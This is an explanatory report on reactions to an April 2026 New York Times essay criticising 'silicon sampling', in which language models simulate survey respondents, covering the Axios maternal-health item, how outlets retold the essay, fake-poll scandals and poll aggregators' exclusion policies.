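# Reactions to the April 2026 New York Times essay on silicon sampling in the press and the polling industry

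## The Axios story and the essay that followed

Silicon sampling replaces answers from real people with answers from a language model playing the role of many invented people. Start-ups sell the results mostly to businesses, but some have reached the public as opinion polls. On 6 April 2026 The New York Times published *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, a guest essay against the practice by two academics, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht. Their example was a short item on the news site Axios, which had reported that "a majority of people" trusted their doctors and nurses. An AI start-up called Aaru had simulated all the respondents.

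News outlets summarised the essay, while pollsters, poll aggregators (organisations that combine polls into an average or forecast) and companies selling simulated respondents (invented people whose answers a language model supplies) argued over silicon sampling. Only some of them were replying to Weatherby and Recht. Others had written about the Axios story before the essay came out, or were publishing work they had begun for other reasons. They disagree about whether ordinary polls are already models, how accurate simulated respondents are, whether such respondents have anything to do with polls that underestimated Donald Trump's support, and whether clear labelling would settle the matter.

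### What a poll is

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks by questioning a small part of it, the sample. The reasoning behind this is very good when the sample is truly random. In *Polls Without People*, a post written for a graduate course on forecasting, Recht (2026) explains that if a pollster draws people at random and asks them a yes-or-no question, the share of yeses in the sample will usually be close to the share in the population. The expected gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size and hardly depends on the size of the population.

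The margin of error is the range within which chance alone should move a random sample's result, by convention 19 times out of 20. When opinion is about evenly divided, it is about 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of respondents. A poll of 600 people therefore has a margin of about plus or minus 4 points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 2,400 people.

This figure covers only chance error. If the people who answer a pollster differ from those who don't, the result also has a bias, an error in one direction that does not shrink when the pollster asks more of the same sort of people. *All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) opens with a recent example of how far a poll can miss. Chris Pappas won New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary in September 2026 by 32 points, after one University of New Hampshire poll had put his lead at 13. Late deciders may account for some of the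 19-point difference, but chance would seldom produce one that large in a sample of several hundred.

Bias has become the larger worry because so few people now answer. According to Straight Arrow News' *Inside America's political polling problem*, roughly one in three Americans took pollsters' calls about 30 years ago, while The New York Times now reports fewer than one in 50 for its own polls. At those rates, 600 interviews once took about 1,800 calls and now take more than 30,000. Swasey (2026), a pollster for ten years, writes in *Polling has become a playground for grifters, liars, and frauds* that most of the industry has since moved from landlines to online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for money. Panels are much easier to run but, in Swasey's view, far harder to get right.

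Pollsters adjust such samples by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age, sex and education. Recht points out that this assumes the people who answered think like the people in the same demographic group who did not. Pollsters can check the ages in a sample against the census, but they have no such record to show whether 25-year-olds who fill in surveys for money hold the same opinions as those who would never do so.

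### How silicon sampling works

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text is people giving their opinions, so a model can produce a plausible answer to a survey question in the voice of almost anyone. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, a post on the forecaster Nate Silver's site, describes the simplest way to use this ability to produce something that looks like a poll.

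The operator first writes a persona, a short description of the person the model should answer as, such as a white, college-educated woman who lives in Utah and makes $70,000 a year. The operator then gives the model the persona and the survey question, records the answer, and repeats the process for a few thousand personas. Finally, the operator adds up the answers. The output has the same form as any pollster's, with a topline (the overall result of a question) and results for subgroups such as voters under 30.

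The operator doesn't have to search for hard-to-reach people. Personas cost almost nothing, so the operator can write as many young men without degrees as are needed to match the census. The sample therefore matches the population before the first question, whereas a pollster has to adjust the sample after the interviews. But the operator can't choose whether these personas think like real young men without degrees.

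Commercial systems add to this basic method. Aaru gives each simulated respondent news that such a person would be likely to read, according to Silver Bulletin. A rival called Electric Twin uses data that its clients already hold about the audience being simulated. Ben Warner, Electric Twin's co-founder, told Silver Bulletin that the task is to take a lot of information on, for instance, 5,000 people and predict how they would respond to another question. Some companies build digital twins, which are simulated respondents each made from data about one real person.

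The size of a simulated sample means much less than the size of a real one. 50+1 (2026), a poll aggregator that wrote about the Axios story the week after it appeared and before the essay, points out that an operator can generate 500 simulated respondents or 50,000 without learning anything new about the public. With 50,000 respondents, the formula above gives a margin of error of 0.4 points. That calculation is correct, but the margin only measures how close the result is to the average the model would give if the operator kept generating personas indefinitely, not how closely the model matches public opinion.

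Academic work on silicon sampling goes back several years. Recht's reading list for the forecasting course starts with *Out of One, Many*, a 2023 article by Lisa Argyle and colleagues on using language models to simulate human samples. Recht first heard of silicon sampling from Kevin Munger at a conference in 2024 and, by Recht's own account, scoffed at it. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Recht counts several hot start-ups and hundreds of research papers two years later. One of the start-ups, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to 50+1.

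### The maternal health "poll"

Heartland Forward is a non-profit in Bentonville, Arkansas, that works on the economy and health of the central United States. On 19 March 2026 it launched a campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate within five years, mainly through action by the states. It had commissioned research for the campaign from Aaru, which New Statesman (2026) describes as a billion-dollar New York start-up.

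Heartland Forward published the results in a two-page summary, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026). *Maternal Health Poll* reported that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem, but only 43.6% understand that the United States has a higher rate than comparable countries. Most respondents supported policy changes, with 78.8% in favor of more federal funding, 75.7% in favor of longer Medicaid coverage after birth, and 79.2% in favor of employers providing paid maternity leave. Just over half trusted physicians (52.6%) and nurses (52.1%). Among Black respondents, 51.1% were extremely concerned, compared with 28.8% of white respondents. The share was 14.9 points higher among women than among men.

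These numbers resemble those that advocacy groups routinely publish, but a few are strange given that the respondents were simulated. Heartland Forward reported that nearly 60% of respondents had been through complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had, and that the figure was 67.7% among rural respondents. Simulated respondents have no such experiences, so the 67.7% is a model's estimate of how often rural Americans would report them. The estimate may be good, but health researchers normally get such figures by asking people, and a reader would assume that someone had asked.

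Heartland Forward wrote that majorities "in every audience" trusted physicians and nurses, and the study covered fifteen audiences that differed in geography, race, gender, insurance and education. If trust in nurses is 52.1% overall and no audience is below half, then none of the fifteen can be more than about two points below the national figure. It would be possible, but a little surprising, for no real group of Americans to fall further below it, and sampling noise alone would tend to push one or two of the smaller groups under 50%.

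Heartland Forward did disclose the method. In its press release, Heartland Forward (2026) wrote throughout of a "poll", its "respondents" and what Americans "report", then explained in a closing note that Aaru had used a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". Readers who already know about silicon sampling will understand that phrase, but anyone else could easily take it for a technical remark about a survey of adults, because its second half describes one. Heartland Forward was plainer in the two-page summary, where it explained in a box at the end that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data" and claimed that the approach escapes the bias of traditional polls. It gave no exact number of simulated respondents and, as Silver Bulletin complains, didn't really explain how the model works.

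Axios covered the launch the same day, in an item built around a telephone interview with Olivia Walton, who founded Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. Axios' *Olivia Walton* used the trust finding to support her case, citing Aaru's new research as showing that most people "trust their own doctors and nurses", and followed this with her view that a national effort "would be less well received" than one led by the states. This was already a broader claim than the one in Heartland Forward's summary, which dealt with physicians and nurses as messengers on maternal health, and the majority was thin, at 52%.

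The original item did not indicate that Aaru's findings came from software. Axios later inserted the words "an AI simulation research firm" after the company's name and added an editor's note at the foot about the change. The note is undated, but Weatherby and Recht mention it, so Axios must have added it by 6 April. The item still includes the sentence about what "a majority of people" trust, and readers have to infer from the description of the firm that these people are simulated.

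The figures had meanwhile appeared in a second Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags*, which its Northwest Arkansas newsletter ran on 31 March. The story repeated that "88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue" and that more than two-thirds support increased federal funding, Medicaid expansion and paid family leave. It credited the numbers to the non-profit and to "Heartland's data". It does not mention Aaru or simulation, and it has no editor's note. The writer had evidently read the earlier item, because the story quotes what Walton told Axios's Mike Allen. But the 88% figure is not in that item as it now stands, so it probably came from Heartland Forward's own material, which has the disclosure at the bottom.

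The second story is arguably more telling, and it has had much less attention. An attentive reader of the first could at least look up Aaru. Twelve days later, the second story presented the figure as a plain fact about Americans, backed by a respectable non-profit, and nothing in the text gave readers a reason to doubt it.

### What Weatherby and Recht argued

Weatherby directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, and Recht is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither is a pollster. Weatherby (2023), in *“Stats Bros” Are Sucking the Life Out of Politics*, had already criticized the culture of election numbers, accusing Nate Silver, the broadcaster Steve Kornacki and other "data nerds" of misleading left-liberal voters. The two authors' objections to silicon sampling grew out of older objections to polling, and this history shapes the essay.

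They open with the Axios story and write that its findings "were made up". They say silicon sampling is "suddenly everywhere" and think the reason is obvious. Telephone polling has become very hard and web polling too uncertain, so a method that removes "the messy, costly part of asking people what they think" will find buyers, particularly at a small fraction of the usual cost and time.

Their objection rests on the purpose of polls. Tangermann, in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes their central claim that polling data has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans". They conclude that replacing real polling data with simulations will "worsen our broken information ecosystem, and sow distrust". On their premise, a simulated figure that summarizes nobody's beliefs has no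 value, even if a real survey would have produced the same number.

The next part of the argument concerns ordinary polls. Awesome Capital's *No Real People Were Polled* (2026), a blog's repost of a ZeroHedge article, prints it at length without quotation marks. Tangermann quotes one clause from the same passage as Weatherby and Recht's own words, so most of it is very likely theirs. The passage describes a hypothetical pollster whose sample is 80% Republican and 20% Democratic. The pollster believes that the country is closer to evenly split and rebalances the answers to fit. The published percentages are then the output of a model, and since pollsters disagree about which traits to weight, each model depends on its maker's assumptions.

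The evidence for this is an experiment that Nate Cohn, The New York Times's chief political analyst, ran in September 2016. Cohn took the raw data from a Times poll of Florida by Siena College, with 867 respondents, and sent it to four outside teams. Each was free to estimate the contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump as it liked. Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, wrote up the results as a member of one of the teams:

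| Team | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
| Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| Siena College, for The New York Times | Clinton +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump +1 |

All five teams worked from the same answers by the same people, so sampling error explains none of the difference between their results. The difference comes entirely from decisions that analysts make afterwards, chiefly about who is likely to vote and which traits to match to the electorate. Scientific American highlighted the most awkward result, that the teams disagreed about who was winning.

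Gelman's account also shows how ordinary such a decision can be. The team used multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates opinion in many small demographic groups and then combines the estimates according to each group's share of the electorate. The team also adjusted for party registration. The sample had a larger share of registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters, so the adjustment gave them less weight, which was the main reason Trump came out ahead. The team could have used the party that respondents said they identified with, or both measures together. It chose registration because the 2012 voting records already supplied the figures, whereas the alternatives required extra estimation.

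The test seems to be weaker evidence than the essay suggests. The passage in Awesome Capital's repost describes the five-point range as larger than the margin of error typical of random sampling. Recht went further in October, writing in *Polls Without People*, with a link to Cohn's article, that different models can move estimates "far outside the 'margin of error'". Recht's claim is too strong for this poll. A sample of 867 has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, but that applies to one candidate's share. The five-point range is in the gap between two candidates, where the margin is nearly twice as large, six to seven points here, so the range falls within the margin of error.

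Gelman made a related point at the time. A range of five points across these estimates corresponds to a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 2 points on the gap, or about 1 point on either candidate's share. Chance alone gives a share in a sample this size a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the two kinds of error are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 2.0 points. The analysts' choices therefore increased the uncertainty by about a sixth. The printed margin of error leaves out this increase, but chance still accounts for most of the uncertainty.

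Weatherby and Recht found Cohn's experiment alarming because it suggested that pollsters could use modelling to nudge results and so "influence public opinion itself, rather than merely to report what the public thinks". The experiment shows that competent people trying to get the answer right will get somewhat different answers, but it offers no evidence of nudging. When a reader asked Gelman whether pollsters had a thumb on the scale, he replied that the metaphor doesn't quite work, because some adjustment is needed and there is typically no reasonable unadjusted number to tilt away from. Pollsters with bad motives could certainly use adjustments to skew results, but pollsters who skew them by guessing wrong about turnout are probably more common.

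After casting doubt on ordinary polls, the essay argues that silicon sampling is worse. Big Muddy Blog, which discussed the essay a few days after it appeared, summarizes the argument as saying that polling is expensive, difficult and already prone to bias, and that the shortcut magnifies the bias instead of curing it. The reasoning appears to be that a pollster who weights a sample makes assumptions about how much each person's answer should count, while in a simulated sample assumptions also determine the answers themselves. Those assumptions include whatever the model has absorbed from its training text about how a woman in Utah talks.

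ZeroHedge's article also invokes Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who wrote *Public Opinion* (1922), for the warning that democracy depends on an accurate picture of the public will. The phrasing may be ZeroHedge's and not the professors'. Lippmann is an awkward authority to cite in support of polling, because *Public Opinion* argues that people respond to the pictures of the world in their heads, which are often poor, and he doubted that the public had a settled will on most questions. Recht invoked him in that more sceptical spirit in *Frontiers in Making up People*, observing that a hundred years after Lippmann there is still no satisfactory account of what it means to measure public opinion.

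Weatherby and Recht end by warning that "pure fictions" are close to passing for "scientific and political knowledge", and that unless people pull back, "our understanding of society might become artificial, too".

Several people who responded to the essay noticed a tension in its argument. If a poll matters because it sums up what real people believe, then a weighted poll differs in kind from a simulated one, because it still contains answers that can surprise the pollster. But if the published number is already the output of a model, simulation begins to look like an extension of what pollsters have long done, and a company selling simulated respondents could quote half of the essay in its own defence.

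Recht returned to the subject in October, six months after the essay, and distinguished measurements from forecasts. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast only has to come true, which doesn't require talking to voters. Recht thinks pollsters could probably drop their interviews, keep their models and still predict elections well, and grants that language models are "excellent" for prediction. On Recht's view, though, the results would still not measure what anyone thinks, even if a simulated poll matched a real one to the decimal.

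## How news outlets retold the essay

The Straits Times in Singapore reprinted the essay within a day, on 7 April, as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026). The headline names the practice and drops the original's "for good". The reprint opens with Weatherby and Recht's account of the Axios story, which says that anyone who clicked through Axios's links would have found that the poll was a simulation. Heartland Forward had disclosed the method, though not very clearly, and Axios had left it out. Most later versions omit the detail about the links, which makes the episode sound like a deception that somebody later exposed.

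### Political lean

Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, summarised the essay on 8 April. It added a claim from Wynton Hall, its social media director, that language models lean left because of the data developers train them on. This differs from Weatherby and Recht's complaint that no real people answered the questions.

A lean like this could remain even if the simulated sample matched the population perfectly. Suppose 45% of the personas are Republicans, the same share as in the population, and the model has 80% of them approve of Trump when 88% of real Republicans would. Trump's overall approval in the poll would then be 3.6 points too low.

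Some evidence supports Hall. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarises a test by G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight, in which even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. Key's New Statesman article on silicon sampling, *It's kind of like magic* (2026), describes an academic study led by Shibani Santurkar, which found that the opinions in language models' answers did not match those of the US public.

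The Santurkar study complicates Hall's explanation. According to Key, the models' answers moved closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people after fine-tuning with human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind rated highly. So at least part of the lean came from the ratings and not from the text the models first learned from. The ratings are also training data, in a sense, so Hall might accept this as a refinement of the explanation.

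A bigger difficulty is that political lean doesn't seem to account for the worst errors. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points. If political lean were the main problem, one would expect the question about Trump to be among the worst. The pattern looks more like a system that does well on questions pollsters already ask all the time. (Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.)

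In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Hall would expect the errors for Republicans, but a simple tilt to the left doesn't obviously predict the errors for Black adults, a heavily Democratic group.

The two complaints also call for different remedies. A steady lean is about the easiest error to correct. If a model always puts Trump's approval 4 points too low, the operator can add 4 points. The operator needs real polls to find the size of the correction, which may not work on the next question, but a company could reasonably claim progress. It could also answer Hall by training a more conservative model. Neither step would satisfy Weatherby and Recht, because a politically neutral simulation still doesn't contain anyone's opinion.

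### One sentence, two targets

ZeroHedge, a financial blog hostile to the mainstream press, published its version on the same day as Breitbart. The repost by Awesome Capital shows that ZeroHedge did not name Weatherby or Recht and said only that "the NY Times reports" on silicon sampling, so a reader would mistake an opinion essay by two academics for the newspaper's own reporting.

Weatherby and Recht had written that the Axios findings "were made up". ZeroHedge called silicon sampling "the outright fabrication of public opinion by machines", and used some form of the word "fabricate" six times, counting the headline. In survey research the word normally means inventing data without running any procedure, which is not what Aaru did. ZeroHedge also claimed that operators prompt their models to produce whatever opinions "the client wants to see", but gave no example. Its last heading, "Fake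 Polling Also Picked Kamala Harris", refers to an Aaru simulation that projected a narrow Harris win in 2024.

ZeroHedge wrote that the point of polling has always been to capture what people actually think, then added in brackets that this comes after "oversampling your preferred party" to make Hillary Clinton look popular. The bracketed remark is the part of the article that is about ordinary polls.

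Pollsters do oversample small groups, to measure their views more precisely. In a poll of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies about 50 respondents, and a result for that group alone has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the pollster interviews 350 more of them, the margin falls to about 5 points. Each of the 400 is then weighted as one eighth of a respondent in the overall result, so the group still makes up 5% of it. Oversampling would skew the overall result only if the pollster left out this weighting.

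ZeroHedge put its joke about rigging samples for Clinton just before the passage on weighting that it shares with the essay. In that passage, Weatherby and Recht's hypothetical pollster has too many Republicans in the sample and is trying to correct for it. After the joke, the correction looks like another trick. ZeroHedge then described Nate Cohn's Florida experiment without mentioning that one team had put Trump ahead, mainly by giving registered Democrats less weight because the sample had too many of them.

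ZeroHedge's article mostly attacked simulated polls. It sneered at real polls once, but a few paragraphs later it defended traditional polling, which "at least began with real responses from real citizens", and complained that silicon sampling removes them.

Some of the story's details became less accurate as it spread. Axios corrected its item and kept it online, but one machine-written summary of the ZeroHedge article stated that Axios had retracted the claims.

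Futurism's article, by Tangermann, followed on 11 April and is much closer to the essay. Tangermann named both authors, quoted them repeatedly and ended with their closing lines, but the tone was his own. The headline is about "foolish pollsters" asking AI "what voters would say", although the client in the Axios case was a non-profit and the subject was trust in doctors. Tangermann also wrote that silicon sampling had "tricked" Axios, which is unfair to Heartland Forward, given its disclosure. Futurism had already taken this line in 2025, when Al-Sibai wrote in an article on Morris's earlier test that AI was "clearly not up to the job".

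Tangermann changed the essay's argument in one place. Weatherby and Recht warn that modelling might let ordinary pollsters, who work with answers from real people, "influence public opinion itself". Tangermann applied the same words to the practice of "making up responses wholesale using AI". He also left out Cohn's experiment and reduced the essay's criticism of ordinary polls to a neutral remark that pollsters have long relied on statistical models.

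ZeroHedge and Futurism used the same sentence from the essay against different targets. ZeroHedge presented it as a charge against pollsters in general, shortly after a joke about rigging, while Futurism presented it as a charge against AI companies. Tangermann's version is easier to defend because it doesn't suggest that pollsters nudge their results, but it is less faithful to the essay on this point.

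Tangermann also cited two academic papers. Researchers at Northeastern University concluded in 2025 that silicon samples are "generally not reliable substitutes for human respondents, especially in policy settings". They found that models often stereotype groups, and blamed biased training data and the models' safety filters. They recommended using AI to improve research design while keeping human samples as the standard for data.

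The second paper, by Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the University of Bern, is closer to the essay's argument. Cummins found that an operator makes many choices in generating a silicon sample, and that even a few of them can greatly change how well the sample matches human data. Cohn's experiment had a similar result, except that an operator's choices also affect the answers themselves.

### Coverage in May

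By May, journalists were using the Axios story to introduce a wider subject. Key's article appeared in the New Statesman, a British political magazine, on 5 May. Key quotes one phrase from the essay, that silicon sampling is "suddenly everywhere", and credits it to a New York Times op-ed without naming the writers. The rest of the article is reporting, mostly on British companies, and Key leaves out the argument about weighting.

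The essay's criticism of published polls doesn't quite fit some of the uses described in the reporting. Jon Nash, co-founder of the research company Prime Radiant, told Key that the company was building tools for a forthcoming mayoral election in Britain. Canvassers could ask the system which topics to raise and get suggestions for each street. Newspapers wouldn't print the output, so if the system is wrong, the campaign wastes some of its volunteers' time and perhaps loses, but the public isn't misled about its own opinions.

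Government use is harder to judge. Key points out that British governments often seem to leak Budget measures to see how people react, and then appear to make a U-turn on policies they never announced. Ministers could test the same measures privately on a simulated public. The Spectator reported in 2025 that Morgan McSweeney, then Downing Street's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. This use need not put anything false in print either, but a government that acted on a bad simulation could do a lot of damage. Nash said there was "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because it lacks credibility.

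Several of the people closest to the technology were wary of it. Fintan Smith, who worked at the polling company YouGov before co-founding a research start-up, thought simulated respondents might work for a routine market research tracker but would fail on anything new. He said a language model would have no reference point for how voters would react if the party leaders put on chicken costumes and ran around Westminster hitting people. Morris, Leff and Enns also found larger errors on newer questions. James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells simulated audiences, told Key that politicians should still speak to real people.

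The headline gives a different impression. It includes the phrase "why pollsters are replacing people with bots" and a quotation calling the result "kind of like magic". The quotation is from Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a Princeton computer scientist, who was describing hybrid samples, in which researchers add simulated respondents to a real survey. He said he did not mean a "purely silicon survey". Most of Key's interviewees also said they were adding to human research and did not expect to replace it.

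A week later, Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026) addressed the coverage itself. The interview with Pew's methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, starts from "recent news stories" that "may appear to spell doom for the polling industry", and links to both the Futurism article and the essay. Besides companies that openly simulate respondents, it mentions people who use AI to fake answers to real surveys and human respondents who don't answer in good faith. Readers who had seen only the headlines could easily have confused these three problems.

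Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing, researchers at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, wrote the last of the May articles, IPS Commons' *AI use needs a cautionary pause*. The broadcaster CNA first published it on 28 May. Pereira and Xing responded to the Axios story and did not mention the essay. They wrote that the findings "were later found to be computer simulations", so they, too, left out the disclosure.

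They are fairly positive about the technology and think it could help officials spot concerns early and get a quick sense of how people might react to a policy. But they worry that organisations will then hold fewer interviews and focus groups, and so miss what comes out only in follow-up questions. For instance, someone may support a policy but doubt that the government can carry it out, and a single predicted answer would record only the support.

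Pereira and Xing also raise an objection that applies even if the models' predictions are accurate. They ask how it would feel to be told, in effect, that nobody asked for your views but a model predicts what you would have said. They argue that people are consulted partly so that they can be heard, and point to the Forward Singapore exercise, in which the government engaged more than 200,000 people.

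This argument is a better defence of public consultation than of polls. A poll of 1,000 people leaves out nearly everyone in the country, and pollsters also use some kind of model to infer their views. People who weren't asked can at least know that people like them had a say, which has some value, but much less than being heard themselves. Pereira and Xing recommend using AI to support listening and treating its output as a starting point.

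The six versions compare as follows:

| Outlet | Date (2026) | Use of the essay | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | 7 April | Reprint | New headline |
| Breitbart | 8 April | Summary | Hall's claim about political lean |
| ZeroHedge, as reposted by Awesome Capital | 8 April | Argument with unmarked shared passages | "Fabrication"; the oversampling jibe |
| Futurism, by Tangermann | 11 April | Summary with quotations | Mockery; two academic papers |
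| New Statesman, by Key | 5 May | One phrase | Reporting on British companies |
| CNA, republished by IPS Commons | 28 May | None; a response to the Axios story | The value of being consulted |

### From simulated polls to rigged polls

Weatherby and Recht had warned that simulated polls would "sow distrust". ZeroHedge's remark about oversampling shows how easily that warning can become a reason to distrust every poll. ZeroHedge did not argue for doing so, but there is a respectable argument for it, which events later in 2026 strengthened.

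In August, a little-known firm called Median Strategies revealed that it had invented surveys in Wisconsin and Los Angeles as a "short-term social experiment". *Fake Surveys and Big Misses*, an article in Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants, describes the anger of pollsters, some of whom blamed news outlets and poll trackers for not vetting the numbers. Real polls had also just missed badly in the Democratic primaries for Senate in Michigan and governor in Wisconsin.

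*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a similar, later case. A firm called Wedgewood Polls first appeared in June with a poll of the Louisiana Senate primary, then released a series of general election polls. The New York Times, 50+1 and two other major aggregators picked up its numbers. On 20 October Wedgewood admitted that it had no "real data behind the vast majority of our releases". One aggregator, Decision Desk HQ, removed 17 of its polls. By then the numbers had also appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. Campaigns had been following Wedgewood too, according to eNCA's *'Fake' pollsters hit US midterms* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

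Writing in the conservative Washington Examiner, Faria (2026) concluded in *The polling industry keeps falling for (and promoting) fake polls* that the industry accepts fake polls when they fit the story people are already telling about a race. None of these articles is a reply to the essay, and the firms invented their numbers rather than simulating respondents. But if invented polls can stay in several averages for months, as these did, then looking plausible beside other polls is weak evidence that a pollster interviewed anyone.

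A sceptical reader could also cite the second Axios story, the low response rates of real polls and the disagreement among Cohn's teams. Ordinary newspaper readers have no practical way to check how a poll was made, so it seems reasonable for them to give most individual polls little weight. The essay supports much of that conclusion.

It doesn't support the further claim that pollsters rig their results. Rigging requires someone to intend a particular outcome, and Weatherby and Recht say only that modelling makes nudging possible. The misses in Michigan and Wisconsin came in contests between Democrats, so they can't be evidence that pollsters as a group tilt results towards Democrats over Republicans. Faria's charge is essentially one of credulity, which fits the facts better, because in both cases an obscure newcomer supplied the fakes and more established organisations failed to check.

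50+1 did eventually examine Wedgewood's raw data, which the firm handed over on 15 October. Wedgewood confessed five days later, after 50+1 had asked for comment. This is only modestly reassuring, since 50+1 had been carrying Wedgewood's polls, and Median Strategies' fakes came to light because that firm announced them.

The word "fake" had meanwhile taken on a wider meaning. Silver Bulletin had called AI polls fake in contrast to real polls, which collect new data about what people think. In October, below its account of Wedgewood, Innovating for the Public Good linked to a Talking Points Memo story that reported in its headline that Trump's chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, had called "the polls" fake. Weatherby and Recht had feared roughly this kind of distrust, though invented polls probably did more than simulated ones to encourage it that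 month. The distrust also undercuts their case against silicon sampling, because replacing ordinary polls with simulations would do little harm if ordinary polls were already worthless.

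## Pollsters and poll aggregators who say a simulation is not a poll

Most of the pollsters and aggregators who objected to silicon sampling did not share Weatherby and Recht's doubts about ordinary polls. Their work depends on such polls, and several of them had made up their minds before the essay came out. Morris (2025), in *AI can't replace polling*, had already compared the practice to an Isaac Asimov story from 1955. In the story, a supercomputer interviews one representative American, works out from the answers how everybody else would have voted, and fills every elected office accordingly. (Asimov's computer does at least interview somebody.)

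### What 50+1 excludes

In late March 2026, Morris's aggregator 50+1, also known as FiftyPlusOne, responded to the Axios story by announcing that it would exclude simulated respondents from its averages and forecasts. The ban covers fully simulated samples, samples that mix real and simulated respondents, and predictions that come purely from statistical models.

The Public Sentiment Institute, a small polling firm, had just "boosted" an online sample of 373 people with 114 AI agents, according to Silver Bulletin, so nearly a quarter of the resulting sample was simulated. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 4.4 points for the combined sample, down from 5.1 for the 373 people alone, although the firm had not interviewed anyone else. Even the co-founder of Electric Twin, which sells simulated respondents, didn't think this approach particularly defensible.

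The first of 50+1's two reasons for its policy is that a poll measures opinion by interviewing people chosen to represent a population, while a simulation only infers what people would probably say. Morris cites George Gallup, who wanted polls to "take the pulse of democracy", and the political scientist Sidney Verba, who held that polls give everyone an equal chance to take part. Better models would not remove this objection, because Morris already accepts that the inference may be close to the truth and thinks very accurate simulations might arrive soon.

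On its own, this reason seems a little weak for an aggregator. 50+1 describes its job as using polls to estimate attitudes and voting behaviour. If a simulation improved those estimates, a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to use it, whether or not it counted as a poll.

The second reason, which deals with that case, is that simulated polls are likely to share their errors. The companies rely on similar models, similar public text and sometimes the same earlier polls. Averaging ordinary polls helps because pollsters make different mistakes, which partly cancel. For example, one may have too many retired people in the sample while another expects too many young people to vote. Ten simulated polls might contain little more information than one, while looking like strong agreement. 50+1 also fears a feedback loop, in which simulations draw on polls that contain simulated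 answers.

The best support 50+1 offers for this is a February 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, which compared language models' daily answers with high-quality polls from the 2024 campaign. Every model overestimated how favourably Americans saw Kamala Harris, often by a wide margin, so an average of the models would also have been too high. The finding covers only one politician, but it is the right kind of evidence because it shows the direction of the errors as well as their size.

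Real polls share errors too, though perhaps to a different degree than simulations do; 50+1 says only that polls' mistakes are "not perfectly shared". A simulation that tended to miss in the opposite direction from the polls could improve an average even if it was less accurate. But an aggregator would need a record of the simulation's misses to know that, and would also have to decide how much weight to give it. Silver Bulletin gives larger samples more weight in its polling averages, with diminishing returns, but a simulation has no sensible sample size to enter.

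Neither reason quite justifies excluding every hybrid. 50+1 sums up its rule by saying that a source that doesn't interview real human beings is not a poll, but the Public Sentiment Institute had interviewed 373 people. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, the Princeton computer scientist, told Key that researchers have a fairly well-established framework for combining simulated and real answers. The ban is easier to defend on practical grounds, because without it an aggregator would have to check each firm's use of such methods, and a firm with good interviews can still publish those results alone.

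A second aggregator, Decision Desk HQ, has a similar rule. Its *Polling Methodology* requires responses from "real people" and excludes the Public Sentiment Institute's polls from its averages, though it keeps them in an archive. The page is undated and gives no reason, so the rule may not have been a reaction to Axios.

The Public Sentiment Institute's later conduct is a much better argument for asking people than anything in 50+1's post. FiftyPlusOne's *Suspending two pollsters*, from August, describes what the firm did in Florida's primary for governor. Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, polled in the twenties among its respondents. The firm found this implausible, so it moved Collins supporters whose "broader profile" resembled that of a rival group of voters towards another candidate, James Fishback. Its polls then greatly overstated Fishback's support. Fishback's campaign had paid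 the firm $1,575 in June, and the firm did not disclose the payment in the two Florida polls it released that month.

50+1 permanently banned the firm for altering the answers, not for using AI. But the firm had predicted real people's votes from their profiles, which is roughly what a simulation is designed to do. It already had their real answers, which contradicted the predictions, and leaving those answers unchanged would have brought Fishback's figure closer to the result.

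That same month, others in the industry restated the principle that polls need people, though they were reacting to fabricated polls, not to the essay. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) condemned Median Strategies' invented surveys and asked people not to confuse them with legitimate polling. Two days later, the president of the survey company SSRS (2026) said, "Behind every data point is a real person."

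### No new answers

Eli McKown-Dawson's Silver Bulletin article came out on 11 April, five days after the essay. It responds to the Axios story and the Public Sentiment Institute's hybrid, and doesn't discuss Weatherby and Recht. McKown-Dawson argues that polling is a way of collecting data. Forecasters may use the data to predict an election, but a poll's main purpose is to find out something new about what people think. Silicon sampling "produces no new data", only a prediction of what a poll would find.

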